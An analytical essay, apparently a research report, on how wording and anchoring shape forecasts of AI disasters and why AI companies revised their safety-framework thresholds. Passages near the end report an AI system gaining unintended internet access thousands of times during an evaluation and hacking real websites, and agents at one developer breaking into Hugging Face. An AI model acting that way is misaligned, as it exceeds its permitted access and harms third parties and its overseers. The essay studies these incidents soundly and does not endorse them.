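| 10,000 | 36% | 1.5% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 0.15% | 33% |
| 1 million | 25% | 0.015% | 23% |
| 10 million | 18% | 0.0015% | 16% |
| 100 million | 16% | 0.00015% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 0.000015% | 7% |

The probabilities fall as the death count rises, so traders didn't ignore the number completely. But the expected number of disasters falls only about 21-fold between 100 deaths and a billion. With an exponent of 1, it would fall 20-fold between 50 deaths and 1,000.

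Very few people set these prices. The market for 10 million deaths had nine traders, who would have to wait until 2040 for most of any profit, so nobody had much reason to correct a bad price. *Probability of AI caused disaster* points out that in a similar series about disasters before 2029, traders gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of at least 1,000. These can't both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

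LEAP's experts are a much better sample, and their forecasts are about as flat. They gave a 1% chance by 2050 to an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, 16 million times as many as in the question about 50 deaths. Together with the 62%, these answers imply an exponent between about 0.18 and 0.28. The comparison is rough because the smaller disaster could also qualify by causing enough financial damage, but thin trading can't be the whole explanation for the flatness.

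A flat curve may reflect what forecasters really believe. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, by the Manifold series' author, recommends starting from some sort of power law, as with plagues and wars. But it also describes people who expect AI deaths to be almost all or nothing, with self-driving cars killing a few people and then an AI killing everyone a few years later. Someone who gives a 7% chance to AI killing everyone must also give at least 7% at every lower threshold.

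Such a belief doesn't explain the middle of the table, though. Even with the 7% subtracted from every row, the exponent between 100 deaths and a million is only about 0.2. Engineered pandemics might account for some of this, since they could easily kill millions. But when a reader asked whether a pandemic from an AI-designed bioweapon would count, Scrooge McDuck hadn't decided. For the largest death counts, that decision may matter more than multiplying the number in the question by ten.

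The Metaculus questions show a similar pattern. In October 2025, forecasters gave an 80% chance to a malfunction that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032, and a 40% chance to one that kills 1,000 or costs $200 billion. If deaths and damage both followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1, the second figure should have been at most 15%. The first question had 141 forecasters and the second had 41, so different people may have answered them, and no individual was necessarily inconsistent.

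Forecasts like these also become evidence for other forecasts. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, published six members' estimates of AI risk, which ranged from 1% to 40%. One member began with figures from Metaculus, including the question about 1,000 deaths, which then stood at 25%. If that estimate was too high because Metaculus forecasters had paid little attention to the number of deaths, the error could spread to judgments about much larger disasters.

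Comparing separate expert surveys suggests a more serious inconsistency. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts in the MIT study gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities alone. LEAP's experts gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance overall, with a quarter of that probability, or about 16%, falling before 2031. The MIT study used the same damage figure and a death count 20,000 times higher, yet its experts gave a higher probability. Those experts may have been more worried than LEAP's. The MIT study also counted "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", such as the collapse of democratic norms, which LEAP did not.

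A proper test would randomly assign each forecaster one death count, so that the number was the only difference between groups. People who see several death counts side by side can make their answers consistent without thinking carefully about any of them. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters considered both AI catastrophe and AI extinction. The forecasters gave extinction the lower probability, as logic requires, but that doesn't show what they would have said if they had seen only one of the questions.

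### How the wording changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that wording had an extreme effect in a survey about human extinction from any cause. In 2023 it asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

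With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government could justify very different risk thresholds depending on which answer it used. But the Institute changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the examples and how much from replacing percentages with odds. The lightning figure may have acted as an anchor, and percentages may have led people to think in whole numbers from 0 to 100.

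In its *FAQ* defending a long-running survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts doubts that the result makes percentage answers meaningless. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. If more thought led people to the tiny numbers, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower risk estimates than others, but their estimates are similar or slightly higher. These are good reasons not to prefer the 1-in-15-million answer, although they don't show that 5% is right.

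Experts may also be less sensitive to the format. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an Institute employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect had probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had views already and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. This was the employee's personal opinion, not an experimental result.

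AI researchers give very different forecasts when surveyors change the wording of a question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers gave the probability that this would be possible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

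The gap between tasks and occupations was even larger. The combined forecast of 1,714 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the combined forecast of 774 researchers didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. Respondents to both questions were also told to consider what was possible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

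People answered the occupations version after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that seemed hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some may have interpreted the questions differently in other ways. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, which would make the headline date much later than 2047.

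These dates come from the 2023 survey and are getting old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still used the 2023 results as the most recent from a large expert survey. The wording effects are more likely to last than the dates, since surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found a gap of more than sixty years between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations.

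The writer of a question can also shift people's probabilities by choosing which answers to list. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen divided the same possibilities into different categories and found that people's probabilities moved toward an equal share for each category. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

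The Manifold question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* offers seven dates up to 2100 and a single option for "Never". Splitting the probability equally among the eight options would give the dates a total of 87.5%. Suppose a trader believes there is a 10% chance of such a disaster by 2100 but moves their forecast a quarter of the way toward an equal split. The trader would forecast 20% if the only options were "by 2100" and "never", but 29% with these eight. The eight actual traders gave the dates a total of 78%, but nobody knows what they would have forecast with a shorter list.

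Size categories can hide a power law in the same way. In Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, traders gave 5% each to a disaster with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, one with 10,000 to 100,000, and one with more than 100,000. The market counted each $1 billion of damage as 1,000 deaths. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the combined 15% would be split into about 13.5%, 1.35% and 0.15%. Fox and Clemen would predict equal shares, although the market had only three traders.

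The meaning of a percentage can depend on the question's wording. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of its panelists would choose each as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the experts' average of 23% for rapid progress as a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the question was about panelists' answers, and that panelists had no option for "none of these". An expected share can differ from a probability, since a candidate whom everyone expects to win 23% of the vote may have almost no chance of winning the election. According to a comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute has since reworded its report.

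### Have forecasters overreacted to AI news?

The largest sudden change in expert forecasts came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. Between the same two surveys, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The 13-year change looks like an overreaction because the forecasts for specific tasks changed so little.

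But the concrete forecasts may have been too cautious. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that two years later the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. LEAP's question was easier because substantial help would count, but its experts seem to have expected faster progress than the 2023 researchers did.

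Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that some of the people who gave high probabilities in the Millennium Prize forecasts cited a recent statement from Google DeepMind. The news influenced them, but this isn't necessarily overreaction, because a developer's statement about its own progress can be good evidence.

Forecasts of AI progress made in 2022 were clearly too low. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts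 gave them 24.6%. But the same people overestimated progress in green technology.

In one of LEAP's newer surveys, from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The result was still a surprise, but on such a small test, solving two more problems raises the score by 13 percentage points.

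The spring 2026 survey produced a similar result for the length of software tasks. The record was 1.5 hours on April 20, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Panelists' answers were also fairly stable from one survey to the next. The Institute asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

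People who expected rapid progress were more accurate about benchmarks but still missed other changes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined 421 forecasters, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was 40% for a set of very hard mathematics problems (the result was 40.7%), 88% for a coding test (the result was 80.9%) and 62% for a cybersecurity test (the result was 82%).

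The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecaster expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the question may explain part of the error. It was $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and would have been about $6.4 billion with December's revenue. If forecasters had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to the newer figure, their median would have been about $22 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap. The rest came from revenue growing faster than they expected.

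An outdated starting figure didn't always make forecasts too low. The same survey originally listed a record of 55% on the coding test, and the organisers replaced it with 71.7% several weeks later. Some forecasters reasoned from the old number, yet the median forecast was still too high. Epoch AI published no comparison of people who answered before and after the correction, which would have helped test for anchoring.

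This track record is evidence against the idea that forecasters simply get carried away by AI news. It fits better with anchoring, since anyone who starts from the latest record and adjusts too little will guess too low when progress is fast. But cautious people who had learned from decades of slower progress would make the same mistake. There was good reason for caution in the 2022 tournament, where predicting no change did about as well as individual forecasters across all 38 questions, even though it would have failed badly on AI.

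The forecasters in Epoch AI's study overestimated how much the public would react. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and the result was about 0.6%. They did better on dangerous capabilities, which they underestimated. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did.

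One vivid case influenced forecasts in 2026. In LEAP's survey that May and June, respondents who expected governments to restrict an AI release soon cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. The median expert gave a 50% chance of such a restriction by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't resolve the question, which covered only restrictions on an initial release, because both models were already out. Still, the respondents who took Mythos as a warning were right that governments were close to acting.

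Forecasts of AI deaths are harder to judge because most deadlines are years away. On the Manifold question about $1 billion or 100 lives, traders cut the chance of an incident by the end of 2025 from 15% earlier that year to 8% in October, while the chance by 2030 stayed at 71%. They were allowing for the time that had passed and didn't seem to be reacting strongly to any one event. People who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its harms. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

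## What company safety frameworks changed, and why

If vivid cases distort thresholds, companies should tend to revise their safety frameworks after famous incidents. Outsiders can check this by comparing the old wording with the new and looking at what had recently happened. Anthropic's record is the most useful because the company publishes old versions of its policy and a changelog. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

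The table shows Anthropic's main changes and one of OpenAI's. The recent events are those the drafters probably had in mind, whether or not they gave them as reasons.

| Revision | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason | Recent event | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more testing | The first threshold was a stopgap | OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model | Threshold |
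| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | One threshold for automated AI research | Two: replacing a junior researcher, and dramatic acceleration | To clarify which safeguards each one requires | DeepSeek's sudden fame | Threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked danger | Persuasion is no longer tracked | Other policies cover it | DeepSeek's sudden fame | Threshold |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop insiders compromised by a state | It need not stop other sophisticated insiders either | Theft by insiders adds little to these risks | Claude Opus 4 was about to launch | Safeguards |
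| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Safeguards apply whatever competitors do | Anthropic's own plans are separate from its advice to the industry | One company can't make the industry safe | Anthropic was finding its junior-researcher threshold hard to rule out | Both |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Double the pace expected without AI help | Readers found the old text ambiguous | No obvious one | Threshold |
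| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Weapons "far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse, with a model that replaces a rare expert | To track the danger better | Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model | Threshold |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Double the expected pace | Double both the expected pace and the fastest sustained one | A steady pace shouldn't count | METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report | Threshold |

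The stated reasons for the changes don't include any AI accident. Anthropic mostly described its changes as fixes to the wording or as lessons from using the policy. Companies can leave out their real reasons, so a scare could still have moved one of these thresholds, but the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for models that speed up AI research. One way to cross it was "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defined as effective compute growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic roughly estimated its average growth at 35-fold a year, so two years of growth would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

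A drafter could move this threshold a long way by changing the reference period, without changing the word "double". Anthropic's current example starts from a normal year of 9-fold growth, so double that rate is 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). That is only about 1.2 times as fast as 35-fold growth (ln 81 ÷ ln 35). Anthropic offers the 9 only as an illustration, so comparing it with the 35 doesn't show that Anthropic lowered the threshold.

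A six-year average offers some protection against vivid cases, because one exceptional year makes up only a sixth of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept 2018 to 2024 as the baseline but dropped the estimate of 35. Five weeks later, version 3.1 dropped that baseline period too.

Anthropic said it made the change because the text had two possible meanings. Doubling the rate of progress could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant the first, and that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. It was a little less firm in the changelog, where it described "some substantive changes" to the threshold to reflect what it had intended.

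The two meanings are far apart, as Cotra explains. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, so together they grow 81-fold in two. If compute keeps growing 3-fold, reaching 81 in one year requires a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, and labour must increase by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much research labour.

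Cotra thinks the current figure may be closer to ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If the threshold had been doubled productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it well before November 2026.

Version 3.1 compares the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Outsiders could try to estimate the average pace from 2018 to 2024, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models. The new baseline therefore depends more on Anthropic's judgment and less on any past case.

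It also had an odd consequence, which Anthropic corrected in version 3.4. Suppose AI progress stays at 9-fold a year, but would have slowed to 3-fold without AI, perhaps because chips became scarce. Nine is 3 × 3, so under version 3.1 Anthropic would have crossed the threshold in a year when progress was no faster than before. Anthropic decided this shouldn't count. The threshold was meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and here AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

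Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. Both changes made the threshold harder to cross.

The new baseline gives a lot of weight to one exceptional period, so the threshold depends on what people believe caused that period's speedup. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index until 2025, 15 points in 2025, and 19 points a year since. If AI caused the 2025 speedup, the fastest pace without AI is 10 and the threshold is 20, so the company has almost reached it. If the speedup had other causes and lasted for three generations of models, the threshold is 30.

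This is close to Anthropic's situation. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August 2026 that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, though it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued. METR likewise thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A recent period can therefore make a threshold too loose without frightening anyone, if drafters treat an unusually fast year as the normal pace.

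METR's measurements also depend heavily on the baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, as its main measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

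When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but called that judgment substantially uncertain. Given this uncertainty, the same year of progress could fall clearly below or clearly above the threshold.

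Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, but a model can be much better at research without being much better overall. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses an unreleased model that was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If so, the index could understate how much such a model speeds up research, at least until the research produces better models.

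The July revision made the acceleration threshold harder to cross, so it doesn't look like a response to outside criticism. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its argument overlooked substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. METR also objected to several aspects of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, including that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Responding to this criticism might have led Anthropic to make the threshold easier to cross.

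### Met on expected progress

Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, was dated November 9. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

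As Zinner points out, the system card and the filing can both be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is going. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling to cross the threshold. The 2024 version also covered both projected and observed growth, so the company did not invent the provision in November to justify its decision.

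A good reason to count expected progress is that benchmark scores measure models already built with research from months earlier. Suppose a research speedup begins in January, the first model to benefit appears in June, and the company needs two more models, which arrive in September and December, to be sure of the trend. A rule based on observed progress would then trigger the safeguards nearly a year late.

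Outsiders can't check the decision because the threshold depends on secret forecasts. The filing doesn't name the future models behind the decision, and it gives neither the size nor the date of the speedup Anthropic expects. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from METR's report, along with a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which may be true, was that the information could help other developers move faster.

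Anthropic's public and private statements had already differed in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. Because the estimate was so close to 2, the public statement was misleading about how certain anyone could be, even though it matched the central estimate.

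Anthropic's November decision to declare the threshold met is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid it. The company could have used its latest model as an excuse to wait for more data. But it also had incentives to make the declaration. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks, and the declaration supports the call its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for the industry to slow down.

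### COVID-19 and the models of 2023

In May 2026, Anthropic lowered its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from damage "far beyond" COVID-19 to events comparable to it, although there had been no new pandemic. Anthropic used COVID-19 to describe two quite different levels, which suggests that it was a unit of measurement and didn't determine either level.

COVID-19 is a vague unit of harm. Governments reported about 7 million deaths, and estimates that include unreported deaths are at least twice as high. People may also disagree about whether "comparable" refers to deaths, economic damage or disruption. Anthropic could have set a more precise level by naming a number of deaths, but it would then have had to explain that number, an issue Kasirzadeh complained about in the first version of the policy.

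Anthropic changed the kind of help a model must be able to give, as well as the severity. Under the old wording, a model had to be able to "significantly help" a dangerous group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Under the new wording, it must be able to replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose expertise is now the main barrier. A model that saved an expert team some time might have crossed only the old threshold, while one that replaced a specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross only the new one.

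The May revision was therefore stricter in lowering the required severity and looser in narrowing the kind of help that counts, and nobody can tell which change matters more without knowing what models can do. thezvi considers the missing specialist a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. Anthropic's stated reason for the revision was to "better track the threat model of concern". A reaction to a frightening model would explain the lower severity requirement but not the narrower definition of help.

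A footnote to the new threshold says the model's help should be compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Similarly, one biological threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Both companies deliberately chose an older baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warned that risk can grow in small steps if developers compare each model only with the last one. With a fixed 2023 baseline, developers measure the combined effect of those steps.

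Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age. Even if an evaluator gives volunteers an old model, they will still know what they have learned from newer ones. If the comparison group already knows more than people did in 2023, the experiment will underestimate how much the new model adds. The evaluator may then conclude that the model is below a threshold it has crossed.

### Thresholds Anthropic demoted or dropped

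The first version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had described would require the stronger safeguards.

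This unusually frank explanation of how a company chose a threshold supports critics who say that these levels have little justification, but nothing in it suggests that a memorable case was responsible for the choice. Anthropic needed a threshold before it understood the danger well. The learning account predicts that a company would drop a threshold that turned out to be badly placed, but a company that found the threshold inconvenient would probably have given the same explanation.

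The same 2024 revision loosened some rules that Anthropic had not fully followed. The policy had required new tests every three months, and the latest round was three days late. It had also required tests to allow for a sixfold increase in effective compute, but the tests in one area were not designed to do so. Anthropic extended the interval to six months and stopped requiring a fixed sixfold margin. It argued that rushing made tests worse, and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the margin should be. Both arguments are reasonable, but if the second is right, the sixfold margin presumably had no good basis in 2023 either.

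In May 2025 Anthropic changed its stronger security standard so that it no longer had to protect against as many kinds of insider. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that only a few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk from biological weapons, which came mainly from large numbers of users. The change made the standard easier to meet but left the capability threshold the same.

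The most suspicious change was Anthropic's removal of a separate threshold, in place since 2025, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its framework without that threshold. The remaining one was more demanding and concerned AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic added that it might be sensible to have earlier, less demanding thresholds as well.

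In practice Anthropic gave up less than this suggests. Crossing the old threshold would have required it to write a report explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing misaligned goals. It had already promised to write such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and version 3.0 requires regular risk reports. A company can reasonably stop arguing about whether it has reached a threshold if it will take the precautions anyway, but it also loses a clear test of whether it kept its word.

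Anthropic's main stated reason for rewriting the policy was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen, so it was responding to a hypothetical case.

Critics saw this as a large retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Some of Anthropic's plans are now in a separate roadmap, with goals that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as public and specific. Anthropic can change these goals more easily than a threshold, and someone who followed only the thresholds would miss such changes. By July 2026, for example, Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks were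 feasible within the next year or two, though it still planned to finish the first phase of that work.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models from Low to Critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI kept only the two highest levels, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A year later, Anthropic also made some of its safeguards depend on what other companies did.

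OpenAI explicitly based one of its thresholds on a recent case. A model can reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement by making a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The framework's example is completing the equivalent of the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. If it had taken 40 weeks, the same rule would have given eight weeks.

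This threshold shows two of the signs of distortion, because it matches a recent case and would have been different if that case had been different. But a threshold for acceleration needs a baseline, and OpenAI's own recent pace is relevant evidence. The choice of 2024 is more doubtful, because AI companies made rapid progress that year with a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering. If progress in 2024 was unusually fast, the threshold is too hard to reach, and OpenAI will act too late.

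The factor of five is also larger than Anthropic's factor of two. Assuming the same baseline, a company progressing at three times its normal speed would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the fivefold one. Neither company has published a calculation that explains the difference.

In 2026, failures at OpenAI led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to thezvi, much of the harm was incidental, including the corruption of a training pipeline. The incident is probably the best test in this record of whether a vivid case changes thresholds, because it was famous, involved a frontier developer and showed a dangerous ability being used.

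The incident at OpenAI led Anthropic to examine its own records. According to thezvi, this large review found that Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had not noticed until then. Under the learning account, this was the right response, because an accident at one company led to evidence about near misses at another.

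However, Anthropic doesn't seem to have moved a threshold in response. None of the changes it listed for version 3.4 of its policy concerned hacking, and it was still using that version's acceleration threshold in November. The policy has no separate capability threshold for cyberattacks, which thezvi found odd. If famous incidents easily produced new thresholds, the policy would probably have one for cyberattacks.

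OpenAI's most important decision after the incident was to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. It gave the rating in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, and promised to rewrite its framework. Critical had been the framework's highest level since 2023. Under the 2025 version, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had defined this level before the incident, so the rating is not evidence that the incident moved the threshold.

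The incident may also have influenced the rating without changing the threshold. An evaluator who had just seen AI agents break into a real company might have found an ambiguous test result more worrying. Availability would then have raised the estimate of Astra's abilities. But the incident was also real evidence about what OpenAI's agents could do, so a higher rating afterwards could have been correct.

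The promised rewrite is a better place to look for a changed threshold. Stricter rules for isolating agents during tests would change the safeguards in direct response to what went wrong, while a lower level for Critical would change the threshold itself. If OpenAI set the new level at roughly what the agents did to Hugging Face and gave no other justification, we would have good reason to suspect that the incident had distorted the threshold. If it raised the level so that Astra no longer counted as Critical, convenience would be a more plausible explanation.

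### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the first version, one of the thresholds for AI research gave tripled algorithmic progress as an example. In Anthropic's example, this is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling, though it sounds stricter. Tripled algorithmic progress turns 3-fold growth into 27-fold, and 3-fold growth in compute brings the total to 81-fold. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the number with a substantial acceleration over historical rates. This avoids a poorly justified figure, but leaves more room for argument about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

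In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two risks overlap a good deal. Both companies had seen the same public incidents and the same rapid progress, so a shared memory of recent events can't by itself explain why they moved in opposite directions. Differences in their research, products or views about what belongs in a safety framework are more likely causes.

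### Learning, competition or convenience

Several of Anthropic's revisions loosened a rule at about the time it would have mattered. Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet eight days before first using it. It removed the junior-researcher threshold two weeks after reporting trouble ruling out that the threshold had been met. On July 8, 2026, it made the acceleration threshold harder to cross, one week before the date on which METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it.

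thezvi expects AI companies to behave this way. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the blogger predicts, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. thezvi also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. On this view, the companies' current judgment matters more than their written thresholds. Such judgment could be very good, but it offers little protection from vivid cases, because a threshold set in advance can restrain a frightened or hopeful committee only if the committee follows it.

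The timing of the revisions is weaker evidence than it looks that vivid cases prompted them. Anthropic published five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so anything that happened in that period was within 22 days of a revision. Companies also have a legitimate reason to revise a threshold as models approach it, since ambiguous wording matters little while every model is far below it. Anthropic, for example, had to decide how to treat a steady pace of progress only when AI began to contribute a lot to its research.

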